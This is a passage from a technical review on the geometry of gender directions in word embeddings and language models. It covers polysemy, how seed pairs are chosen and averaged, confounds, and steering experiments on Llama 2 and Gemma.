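The model also shows what becomes of a confound that accompanies gender throughout the vocabulary. Suppose a third attribute, h, marks words for people who rule, and h changes whenever g does. Then h_i h_j always equals g_i g_j, and the terms for the two attributes merge into

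(γ_g + γ_h) g_i g_j

Gender and rule now share one pattern and one axis, so no calculation on the co-occurrence counts can separate them.

The paper lists words in hierarchies and words with several meanings as exceptions to the model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since extended the eigenvector approach to hierarchies of categories like those in WordNet.

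Parallelograms also appear among items whose parts are known. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports tests on models that represent short sequences of digits. For example, if you start with the vector for 2 1 7, subtract the vector for 3 1 0 and add the vector for 3 5 0, the result should lead to 2 5 7. Such sums led to the right sequence 99.2% of the time. Digit sequences differ only in the positions that the researcher changes, whereas nobody can guarantee that "king" and "queen" differ in only one respect.

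### Words with several senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied what happens to a word with several meanings, such as "tie". Imagine that someone labels every occurrence of "tie" in the training text as clothing, a drawn match or something else, and trains a separate vector for each sense. They proved that, in their model of how text arises, the ordinary vector is close to a weighted sum of the sense vectors:

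v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, match) + …

The main step of the proof shows that a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average of its neighbours' vectors. The average over all the word's occurrences is a weighted sum of the averages for each sense, where each weight is the share of occurrences that have that sense.

To test this, Arora and colleagues created words with two known senses by picking random pairs of words and replacing both members of each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia. They then trained GloVe vectors for the made-up words. The average cosine between these vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which affected about 90% of the vocabulary. Real ambiguous words gave weaker but still clear support, with an average cosine of 0.72 to 0.76 between their vectors and the nearest combination of sense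 vectors computed from WordNet's definitions and examples.

For king and queen, with a and b as the shares of each sense, this implies

v(queen) − v(king) ≈ [a₁ v(queen, monarch) − b₁ v(king, monarch)] + [a₂ v(queen, card) − b₂ v(king, card)] + [a₃ v(queen, chess) − b₃ v(king, chess)] + a₄ v(Queen, band) − b₄ v(King, surname)

The band and the surname have no counterpart to cancel them. The other brackets cancel less than one might expect, because the shares differ. Suppose 80% of the uses of "queen" and 60% of the uses of "king" refer to monarchs, and treat each monarch vector as royal plus male or royal plus female. The first bracket is then

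0.8 (royal + female) − 0.6 (royal + male) = 0.2 royal + 0.8 female − 0.6 male

The difference between "king" and "queen" still contains some royalty, even though both monarchs are equally royal. It also contains a remainder from their playing-card senses, which occur in nearly the same contexts. That remainder may have less to do with the order of the cards than with which word appears more often in writing about card games.

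Rare senses can also matter more than their share of uses suggests. If one in ten uses of "king" is the surname, "Luther" is about a tenth as likely to appear near "king" as near the surname alone. On the logarithmic scale that the training programs use, this lowers the value by only 2.3. The weighted sum is an approximation, and it should be least accurate for words that are typical of a single sense.

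*ICA Lens* (2026) applies independent component analysis, which splits vectors into parts that vary separately, to the input vectors of the language model Qwen 3.5 2B. "King" and "queen" share a component labelled "Royal". "Queen" also has strong components labelled "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", and "king" has one labelled "Letter K". The labels are approximate because they summarise the words that researchers found at the top of each component. Judging by them, queen − king in this model includes a difference in spelling. Word2vec has no counterpart to this because it treats each word as an indivisible unit.

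### Removing the pairs from the training text

Chiang and colleagues tested whether a program learns the relation between "king" and "queen" from sentences that mention both, by deleting such sentences and training new vectors. Their main corpus was 80% of the sentences in a web collection of 3 billion tokens. For each relation, they took a list of word pairs and removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair. In another version, they replaced each removed sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the words, to keep the words about as common as before. A stricter version removed every sentence that contained any two words on the list, so "king" no longer appeared in a sentence with "woman" or "uncle" either.

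They trained the vectors with CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from its neighbours. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two gender lists.

| Training text | Family list (Google) | Male–female list (BATS) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.1% | 48.0% |
| Pairs removed | 85.0% | 42.8% |
| Pairs removed, sentences replaced | 82.0% | 43.5% |
| Any two listed words removed | 69.8% | 38.6% |
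| Any two listed words removed, sentences replaced | 72.9% | 40.0% |

The strictest deletion for the family list removed 2.8 million sentences, leaving none with more than one of the 46 family words. The vectors were still right about 70% of the time. On Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.3% for the family list and from 51.8% to 46.5% for the male–female list. Accuracy fell more for some other relations. In the web corpus, removing the pairs lowered accuracy on the world's capitals from 49.4% to 31.3%.

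Sentences containing both words contribute to the regularity. On the family list, pairs that had often occurred together relative to their overall frequency tended to lose more (correlation 0.32). But Chiang and colleagues conclude that most of the regularity comes from what the program learns about each word separately. For example, it can learn that "king" occurs near "he" and "his", and "queen" near "she" and "her", from sentences that contain only one of the two words.

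The attribute model explains why the deletion has so little effect. Eight attributes give 256 words and a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries, and removing all pairs that differ only in gender changes just 256 of those entries. In general, the eigenvalue of the gender pattern grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the deletion grows no faster than the square root of that number. The deletion also had little effect on Wikipedia, where setting the entries for the tested pairs to zero barely lowered accuracy.

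The deletions also count against two of the other explanations. Once "king" and "queen" never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity, so under the theory of Ethayarajh and colleagues they would be infinitely far apart. The paraphrase account requires a distribution that doesn't exist if "king" and "woman" never occur together. The deletions weaken the ratio condition much less, because they change the ratios for a few context words and leave thousands of others nearly unchanged.

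Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that a different pattern is similarly robust. Word vectors for the months form a circle, even when every sentence in which two months occur together is removed from the training text. They prove that this robustness is expected when a hidden variable, such as the time of year, governs how often many words occur together.

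Chiang and colleagues measured analogy accuracy with the question words excluded from the possible answers, which doesn't show how much of the parallelism survived.

The deletions show where the direction comes from but not what it means, because they leave each word's other contexts in place, including those that reflect confounds. "King" still occurs near "reign" and "Luther", and "queen" near "consort" and "Freddie". If kings rule more often than queens in the text, that difference survives the deletion for the same reason that the gender difference does. Finding out how much a confound contributes would require changing those contexts, for instance by training without any text about cards, chess or people named King and measuring how far queen − king moves.

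## How the choice of pairs changes the direction

A gender direction depends on the word vectors a model learned in training, which word pairs a researcher picks, and how they combine those pairs. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* used ten pairs, which did not include queen and king: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male.

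The paper gives three reasons for not relying on a single pair. Words have uses unrelated to gender, as in "oh man!", "man the station" and "to grandfather a regulation". Different pairs also carry different stereotypes, and word counts from any finite text are noisy.

To test each pair separately, the researchers asked people for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", and kept the 50 most popular for each gender. They counted a word as female if its vector was closer to the pair's female word than to the male one. This method sorted 93% of the words correctly with daughter and son, 90% with woman and man, and 75% with Mary and John. So each pair carries a lot of information about gender, but some carry more than others.

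### Averages and principal components

The simplest way to combine n pairs is to take the mean of their difference vectors:

mean = (1/n) Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ = female wordᵢ − male wordᵢ

Researchers often scale each pair's difference vector to length 1 before averaging, so that long differences don't dominate the mean. If the scaled differences are oᵢ, their mean points along the unit vector u that maximizes Σ oᵢ · u.

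The other common method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Here the first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises

Σ (oᵢ · u)²

The order of the words in a pair doesn't change the first principal component, because the calculation squares each difference's projection. Order does matter for the mean. If one pair is entered as king minus queen and the rest as female minus male, the reversed pair partly cancels the others.

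Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts the average of the data, which here would remove the shared direction that the researcher wants to find. The 2016 paper instead subtracts each pair's midpoint from the vectors of its two words, leaving half of the difference vector and its negative. These average to zero, so subtracting the average no longer removes the shared direction.

In the word2vec news vectors, the first component accounted for most of the variance of the ten differences. For ten random vectors, the shares of the successive components declined gradually. Some of the first component's share comes for free, since even ten differences at right angles to one another would give each component 10%. If every two of N differences have the same cosine c, the first component's share is

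1/N + ((N − 1)/N) c

With ten pairs, a share of one half corresponds to a cosine of 0.44. Three of the ten pairs are forms of the same pronoun, which probably raises the figure.

### What averaging removes

Suppose each difference vector is a sum of three parts:

dᵢ = g + s + eᵢ

The target, g, is the change in gender. The shared confound, s, is anything else that changes in the same way in every pair, such as a fall in word frequency. The remainder, eᵢ, is specific to one pair, like the card ranks of the king and queen. The mean is then

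g + s + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

If the remainders are independent and point in random directions, they partly cancel in the mean. The squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths plus the dot products between different remainders, which average out to about zero. If each of the n remainders has length σ, their sum has length about σ√n, and their mean has length about σ/√n. The shared confound, however, has the same length in the mean as in each pair.

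For example, let g have length 1, s length 0.3 and each remainder length 2, all at right angles to one another.

| Number of pairs | Length of averaged remainder | Length of shared confound | Cosine between mean and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

The first ten pairs greatly improve the estimated direction. After about fifty, the confound the pairs share is the larger source of error, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not raise the cosine above 0.96.

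Measuring how parallel the differences are doesn't expose the confound either. In this example, the cosine between any two differences is about 0.21 (1.09/5.09) with the confound and 0.20 (1/5) without it, so the confound makes the list look slightly better.

In practice, the remainders are not fully independent, because some pairs share a relation other than the intended one. King and queen, like husband and wife, can be a married couple, so including both pairs adds less variety than including two pairs that share only the intended relation.

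Switching to the first principal component doesn't remove a shared confound, because the component also points along g + s. It can be worse than the mean when a confound changes direction from pair to pair. Suppose the female word suggests an older person in half the pairs and a younger one in the other half, and the age difference is larger than the gender difference. Age then cancels out of the mean, but the first component points along it. In practice, some word lists for gender have produced a direction for age (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019, cited in Antoniak and Mimno's 2021 paper *Bad Seeds*).

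### Testing a pair against its own average

A natural check on a list is to compare each difference with the average of them all. Fournier and colleagues worked out what this check gives for N differences of length 1. The mean cosine between the differences and their own average equals the length of that average before rescaling. Squaring the length produces N products of a difference with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) products of two separate differences, whose mean is the offset concentration (OCS). So

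mean similarity = √(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

If the differences have nothing in common, the offset concentration is 0, but the mean similarity for N pairs is still √(1/N), because the average includes the difference being tested. That is 0.14 for fifty pairs, 0.32 for ten and 0.45 for five.

The remedy is to leave out the pair being tested and average the others, as Park and colleagues later did for Llama 2. For unrelated differences, the expected cosine is then zero. For related ones it is roughly

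OCS / √(1/(N − 1) + ((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × OCS)

Excluding the tested pair matters most for lists with low offset concentration. The inflection lists in BATS had an average offset concentration of 0.295 with word2vec. For a list of fifty pairs with that value, excluding the tested pair lowers the mean similarity from 0.56 to about 0.53. For the lexicographic relations, with an offset concentration of 0.031, it lowers the mean similarity from 0.22 to about 0.14.

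Leaving out one pair does nothing about a shared confound, which the pair left out has too.

### Replacing one gender pair with another

How much the choice matters in practice depends on the words a researcher wants to measure. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions with each of the ten pairs from the 2016 paper, again using the word2vec news vectors. One of their measures is the length of the profession's vector along the pair's difference:

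score = w · (f − m) / |f − m|

Here w, f and m are the vectors for the profession, the female word and the male word. A positive score means that the profession leans female. "Surgeon" leaned male when the word pair was "she" and "he", but female when it was "woman" and "man".

The researchers measured agreement between the pairs with a kappa coefficient, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.42 for this measure, 0.45 for a close variant, and 0.29 for one based on how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean each way. With the first two measures, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten pairs.

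A profession with a score near zero can change sign after a tiny shift, so sign changes alone exaggerate the instability. But about two-thirds of the swaps from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation, measured across roughly 48,000 common words.

Capitalizing the pair also changed the direction. The direction from "gal" and "guy" agreed with the one from "Gal" and "Guy" hardly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.03 on one measure. The result also depended on whether the scored word was singular or plural. With the pair "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

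The decomposition suggests why single pairs can be highly accurate on words like "waitress" despite these results. "Waitress" has a gender component large enough to outweigh the part of the score that comes from a pair's remainder, whereas the component for "surgeon" is small, so the remainder can determine the result. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Zhang and colleagues also tested animal names such as "lioness" and "rooster", whose gender is part of their meaning, and the measures agreed only slightly to moderately with the correct answers.

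Changing the vectors while keeping the same pair affected the ranking of professions less than changing the pair did. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* ranked professions along the she–he direction in word2vec vectors trained on news and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81.

### A correlation that changes sign

A recent study of Dutch shows that the choice of pairs can reverse a conclusion. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) tests whether words associated with men tend to be more abstract. It builds a gender direction by averaging the male-minus-female differences of five word pairs. Each word's masculine score is the cosine between its vector and that direction. The paper then correlates these scores with people's ratings of how concrete the words are,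 from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). A negative correlation, r, means that more masculine words tend to be more abstract. For about 100,000 English words and phrases, r averaged −0.174 across 12 language models.

For Dutch, they repeated the calculation on 23,758 words with several sets of pairs:

| Pairs used for the Dutch direction | r |
|---|---|
| man and vrouw (man, woman) | +0.239 |
| zoon and dochter (son, daughter) | +0.122 |
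| opa and oma (grandpa, grandma) | −0.136 |
| heer and dame (gentleman, lady) | −0.375 |
| hij and zij (he, she) | +0.365 |
| Mean of five pairs | −0.268 |
| Mean of those five with one left out | −0.148 to −0.339 |
| Mean of ten pairs | −0.292 |
| First principal component of the ten | −0.215 |

Someone who used only the Dutch words for man and woman to define a gender direction would conclude that masculine words are more concrete. Guilbeault and Desikan looked at the words at each end to find out why. The masculine end consisted of colloquial words for a foolish or idle man, probably because Dutch speakers use "man" as an informal form of address. The feminine end had abstract nouns, such as those for motherhood and sexuality. The direction therefore mixed gender with informality and abstractness.

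The pronoun pair hij–zij failed because "zij" means both "she" and "they". The supposedly feminine end of its direction consisted of words such as "we" and "their".

Averaging gave a much steadier result. Whichever of the five pairs the researchers left out, r stayed negative, although its size more than doubled between the weakest and strongest cases. They also tested 27 gendered pairs that they had not used to build the direction, including "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen). The male word had the higher masculine score in every pair.

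That check shows that the direction contains gender, but it could contain other things too. If male words tend to have broader, more generic uses, as "man" does when it means people in general, the pairs could also differ consistently in abstractness. The direction would then include some of that difference, and r would be negative even if gender and abstractness were unrelated in the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers controlled for the frequency and length of the scored words and for the age at which people learn them, and r changed little. They can't control for abstractness in the same way, because it is what they are trying to predict. They would need gender pairs matched for concreteness to tell whether r reflects a link across the vocabulary or only the choice of pairs.

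### Seed lists and shuffled pairs

Researchers who measure bias call the words that define a direction "seeds", and often take them from earlier papers. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers, seven of which had reused older lists. Some lists already contained the association they were used to measure. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which would raise any measurement of how strongly women are associated with domestic work.

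A scholar might want to compare how negatively reviewers write about women in two genres of books. One test of this case measured how close several published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in vectors trained on romance reviews, but their results varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list.

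One way to test a list of word pairs is to shuffle them, so that "mother" might go with "guy", and recalculate the principal components. With vectors trained on *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016, the correct gender pairs had one dominant component and the shuffled pairs did not. But for pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a first component that explained more of the variance. A large first component is therefore weak evidence that a list has isolated its intended concept.

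Shuffling has no effect at all on the mean of unscaled differences, because

(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ mᵢ

The average of the pair differences equals the average female word vector minus the average male word vector, however the words are paired. Averaging the differences therefore compares two groups of words. Pairing can still help a researcher choose balanced groups, since including "queen" means also including "king", but the resulting direction is not evidence that the individual pairs have parallel differences.

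Even the dominant component from the correctly paired gender words reflected baseball as well as gender. The five words closest to its female end were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". At the male end they were "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard was a pitcher for the New York Mets, and the articles came from the baseball season. None of the ten pairs is about baseball, but baseball went along with male words in those articles, so it could affect many pairs at once.

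### Lists with unrelated pairs

A longer list reduces random error only if its pairs have the target in common. *MAFIA* (Jain, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) contains long lists of pairs for several kinds of social bias. Its list for professions includes "king"/"queen", "actor"/"actress", "tyrant"/"queen", "Stockholm"/"Oslo" and "Silicon Valley"/"Hollywood".

The mixture comes from how the researchers made the lists. They took terms from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 with some example pairs to generate a counterpart for each term. For the profession terms, the examples were gender pairs. The model sometimes gave a female form, sometimes made one up, such as "engineeress", and sometimes named another thing of the same kind. The researchers then removed pairs containing very rare words, but filtering by frequency can't detect a wrong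 relation.

Jain and colleagues swapped the two words of each pair in Wikipedia text and trained models on the original and altered sentences together, to weaken the models' biases. They didn't use the lists to compute directions, and the profession list would be poorly suited to finding a gender direction. It pairs "queen" with "king", "monarch", "regent", "tyrant" and "royalties". "Queen" minus "tyrant" may include some gender, but it also includes whatever separates a legitimate ruler from a cruel one. "Hollywood" minus "Silicon Valley" has no obvious gender component.

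The list also contains both "king, queen" and "queen, king". This is harmless for swapping words, which works in both directions, but the two differences cancel exactly in a mean. More generally, if a fraction p of the pairs is reversed, the target in the mean shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its proper length, while the random remainders stay about as large as before. Reversing a quarter of the pairs therefore halves the target.

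### Corrections from human ratings

Another way to improve a direction is to add information that doesn't come from pairs. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, used people's ratings of things such as the size of animals, the cost of clothes and the gender associated with professions. They wanted a direction f along which each word's position matched its rating. If w is a word's vector and y its rating, the error to minimise is

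J_ratings = Σ (w · f − c y − b)²

The constants c and b convert the ratings to the scale of the vectors. Ratings alone worked badly. Most categories had about 50 words, while each GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so some direction nearly always fits the ratings perfectly. When the researchers assigned the ratings to the wrong words, they still got a perfect fit.

They therefore added a penalty for straying from the direction d given by the seed pairs:

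J = α J_ratings + (1 − α) (1 − cos(d, f))

In the best version, they also gave the seed words extreme ratings, so that "dangerous" and "safe" would lie near opposite ends of the danger direction. They measured success by how often two words came out in the right order, where guessing scores about 0.5. With GloVe vectors, the average was 0.64 for the seed pairs alone, 0.54 for the ratings alone and 0.80 for the best combination.

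The 0.80 probably overstates the gain, because most of these comparisons were between a new word and one used for fitting. If the fitted words are in their correct places, a method that put every new word in the middle would get about three-quarters of such comparisons right. The squared error for new words suggests a smaller improvement. It was 0.7 for the best combination, where always guessing the average rating would give about 1.

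The ratings helped most where the seed pairs had failed. For the speed of sports, accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.78. For gender, accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.85 to 0.86 for professions and staying at 0.87 for first names. So the usual gender pairs already give a direction that puts names and professions in roughly the order people would. This is compatible with the disagreements among single pairs, because these seed directions were averages over several pairs.

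Word ratings can in principle reduce a confound shared by all the seed pairs, unlike extra pairs of the same kind. If the seed direction reflects falling word frequency as well as femininity, ratings for common feminine words and rare masculine ones would make the fitted direction depend less on frequency. The confound would remain if the more feminine words rated were also the rarer ones, so the rated words need to be balanced for frequency, as in a well-designed set of pairs.

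## Word pairs inside large language models

Besides checking which words line up with a gender direction, a researcher can add the direction to a language model's internal vector and see which words become more likely. Park and colleagues worked out what should happen if the direction comes from pairs such as king and queen, then tested this on Llama 2, an open model from 2023.

### A concept as a list of pairs

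Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about a text that can change while everything else stays the same. For example, the language can change from English to French while the meaning stays the same, or the person described can change from a man to a woman while the language stays English. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable that depends on the context and influences the next word. A concept with two values yields counterfactual pairs of words, Y(0) and Y(1), such as "king" and "queen".

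Two concepts are causally separable if each can take either value whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable because there is a word for every combination:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

English ⇒ French and English ⇒ Russian are not separable, because a word cannot switch to both languages at once. Gender and card rank are not separable either, because a pack has no female card of the king's rank and no male card of the queen's rank. The theorems below apply only to separable concepts, so they do not establish whether a gender direction also contains card rank.

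As with word vectors, a vector g represents gender among the output vectors if every pair on the list satisfies γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α g for some positive α. Golechha and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this definition assumes each pair belongs to only one concept. "King" and "queen" also fit the change from words starting with k to words starting with q, and from one playing card to the next lower one.

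The objection is serious if the equation has to hold exactly, because a pair on two lists would then force both concepts to have the same direction. The arrow from "man" to "woman" would be parallel to the arrow from "kit" to "quit", since both would be parallel to the arrow from "king" to "queen". But Park and colleagues treat the equation as approximate and average over a list, so the other pairs determine which concept the direction stands for.

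### What holds for any two words

By the softmax formula, the log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). The same formula holds for any two words, such as "toaster" and "king", so the fact that γ(queen) − γ(king) predicts when a model will write "queen" rather than "king" is not evidence for a gender direction.

Evidence has to come from agreement between pairs. If every pair's difference is a multiple of g, substituting αg for the difference gives what Park and colleagues call the measurement theorem:

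log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)] = α λ(x) · g

If the arrows are exactly parallel, one number, λ(x) · g, determines which word is likelier in every pair. Since α is always positive, any context that makes "queen" likelier than "king" must also make "woman" likelier than "man". For example, a competent model gives "queen" a higher probability than "king" after "The most powerful piece in chess is the", so it would also have to give "woman" a higher probability than "man". A model can avoid this if queen − king also encodes something about chess, but then the arrows are only roughly parallel.

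### From measuring to steering

Steering means changing the context vector. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", which should change the odds of male words against female ones and leave every separable concept alone. Suppose the differences between such contexts all lie along one vector, h. They prove that

h · g > 0 and h · f = 0

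where f is the output direction of any concept separable from gender, such as English ⇒ French. Now add c h to the context vector, with c positive. The log odds of "queen" against "king" rise by c α (h · g). The log odds of "roi" against "king" change by a multiple of h · f, which is zero. This is the intervention theorem.

Neither change depends on the context x, so steering at the last layer shifts the odds between two given words by the same amount in every sentence.

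### The causal inner product

Suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so Park and colleagues calculate h from g. The two vectors are not directly comparable, because g is a difference between output vectors and h is added to context vectors. Ordinary cosines are also somewhat arbitrary, because transforming the vectors can change the angles between difference vectors without changing any prediction.

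They therefore look for a different way of measuring angles, an inner product of the form

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ M v

in which the directions of separable concepts are at right angles. They call this a causal inner product. If one exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, then h = M g.

To find the matrix M, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a randomly chosen word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns words drawn from the vocabulary, not from running text, where French passages might be mostly about men. It narrows M down to a family with one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing within the family, so they take the simplest member, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors:

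M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, so h = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

The covariance matrix measures how widely the vocabulary's vectors spread in each direction. Its inverse shrinks directions with a wide spread and enlarges those with a narrow spread. Statisticians call the corresponding transformation of the vectors whitening.

Whitening could weaken a confound that all gender pairs share, which adding more pairs of the same kind cannot do. Suppose the output vectors have a variance of 1 along a gender axis and 9 along a frequency axis, and that the average female-minus-male difference is (2, −1), because the female words are also rarer. Then

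h = (2/1, −1/9) ≈ (2, −0.11)

Steering with (2, −1) would raise the log odds of a rarer synonym, one unit lower on the frequency axis, by 1, while steering with h raises them by only 0.11. Either vector raises the log odds by 4 for a pair that differs only in gender, by two units. The method works here because frequency varies widely among words that have no gender. It would not help with a confound that varies only among gendered words.

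### Results for Llama 2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues used the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They tested 27 concepts, most of them based on BATS relations and the rest consisting of four changes of language and the change from common to less common synonyms. The gender list had only 11 pairs, because both words had to be single tokens. The tokenizer splits "princess", for example, into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no output vector of its own.

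For each word pair, the researchers averaged the differences of the other pairs on the list and projected the omitted pair's difference onto that average, using the causal inner product. They did the same with the differences between 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, including gender, the real pairs aligned with the average much better than the random ones did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

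This is good evidence that the gender pairs have something in common, but weaker evidence about what that is, because random word pairs are a weak control. Fournier and colleagues compared real pairs with shuffled ones from the same list, a stricter control that Park and colleagues did not use. The list of common and less common synonyms also passed the test, so a shared direction need not represent a difference in meaning.

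Most pairs of concept directions were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, and the exceptions generally made sense. The direction for capital letters overlapped with three of the four language changes, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns and English only proper ones. It did not overlap with French ⇒ Spanish, where the capitalisation rules are similar.

Ordinary cosines gave similar results for Llama 2, which surprised the researchers. But the frequency direction overlapped with many unrelated concepts under ordinary cosines and much less after whitening, as expected if frequency is a common confound that varies widely. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, ordinary cosines did not reflect the relations between concepts at all, but the causal inner product still did.

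Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for the Llama result. In their model of language, a context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male. They show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours solutions in which concepts are linear and independent concepts are almost at right angles in the ordinary sense. Other evidence supports whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits vectors into recurring components, to a model's output vectors, and the components had no coherent meaning without whitening.

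Park and colleagues also tested whether a direction taken from word pairs can measure a concept in running text. The French ⇒ Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, and the gender direction, as expected, did not. They compared only passages in different languages, so they did not test whether the gender direction separates texts about men from texts about women.

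### Steering "Long live the"

For the steering experiments, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT write contexts that "king" should complete and kept 15 for which "king" was Llama's first choice. They added the gender vector h at increasing strengths, up to 0.4. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same.

These odds are less informative than they look. The shift is the same in every context, so the 15 contexts amount to one measurement. One of them is "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the", and there the odds move towards "queen" exactly as far as they do after "Long live the". The direction of the shift would not be surprising even for a vector made from the one pair. Writing d for queen − king and steering with Cov(γ)⁻¹d, the log odds rise by a positive multiple of

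dᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ d

This is positive for any two different output vectors, whether d reflects gender, card rank or spelling.

The other words that become more likely are better evidence. The table gives the five likeliest next tokens in three contexts.

| Context | Without steering | At strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king, King, Queen, queen, _ | queen, Queen, lady, woman, women |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king, em, leader, r, King | queen, woman, lady, wife, em |
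| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king, monarch, member, her, person | woman, queen, female, her, member |

The tokens "em" and "r" are the beginnings of words such as "emperor" and "ruler".

"Long live the woman" is an unusual phrase, so the steering vector must have put "woman" on the list. If the vector mainly represented a step down in card rank, one would expect it to promote "jack" rather than "lady", "woman" and "women". If it mainly represented rarity, it would promote uncommon words, but these three are common. Gender explains the lists much better than either alternative.

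Small side effects suggest that the direction captures more than gender. In the third context, "monarch" starts above "member" but ends below it, although neither word is specifically male or female. The vector may also slightly reduce royal status, or "monarch" may lean male in the training text. After "Long live the", "Queen" starts above "queen" but ends below it, so the vector also affects capitalization slightly. In the third context, the token "her", probably the start of "hereditary", rises to first place at strength 0.2, presumably because it is also a pronoun.

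Park and colleagues steered with a vector derived from the average of 11 gender pairs, not with the king–queen difference alone, so the result does not show that queen − king by itself is a gender direction. As with static word vectors, averaging reduces whatever is peculiar to one pair. An easy and informative experiment would be to steer with queen − king alone and check whether "actress" and "woman" gained more than "jack" and words beginning with q.

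### Random concepts are nearly at right angles too

Golechha and colleagues argue that finding separable concepts at right angles means little, because whitening puts almost any set of concepts at right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the output vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented classification of the tokens would then show the predicted geometry. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a space with many dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosines average zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions.

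They tested this on Gemma-2B with categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories showed the same right angles as real ones, and so did categories built on random, untrained output vectors. Words for joy were also roughly at right angles to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

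This weakens the evidence from angles between different concepts. It also makes the stability of "King" against "king" weaker evidence, since a random steering vector would barely affect that difference either. But it does not weaken the evidence from the agreement among gender pairs. If unrelated differences are nearly at right angles, it is more surprising when an omitted pair lines up with the average of the others.

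The experiments of Golechha and colleagues were mainly aimed at a follow-up paper on categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite and so no counterfactual pairs. They estimated a vector for each category from the output vectors of all its words. For a category and a narrower one inside it, such as animal and mammal, they predict that

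v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0

Under the theory, making a text more likely to mention an animal should not change the odds that it mentions a mammal rather than a bird. The theory was tested on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, using Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B.

Their controls address part of the objection. The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. The held-out words scored close to 1 on their category's vector, while random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. The category vectors therefore depend on what the model learned about the words.

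The controls for the right angles are less conclusive. When the researchers replaced the true parent category with a random one, the cosine was far from zero, and they took this as a sign that the right angles reflect meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that this follows from simple algebra. Let c and r be unrelated vectors of equal length, so that c · r is about 0. Then

cos(r, c − r) = (r · c − |r|²) / (|r| |c − r|) ≈ −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

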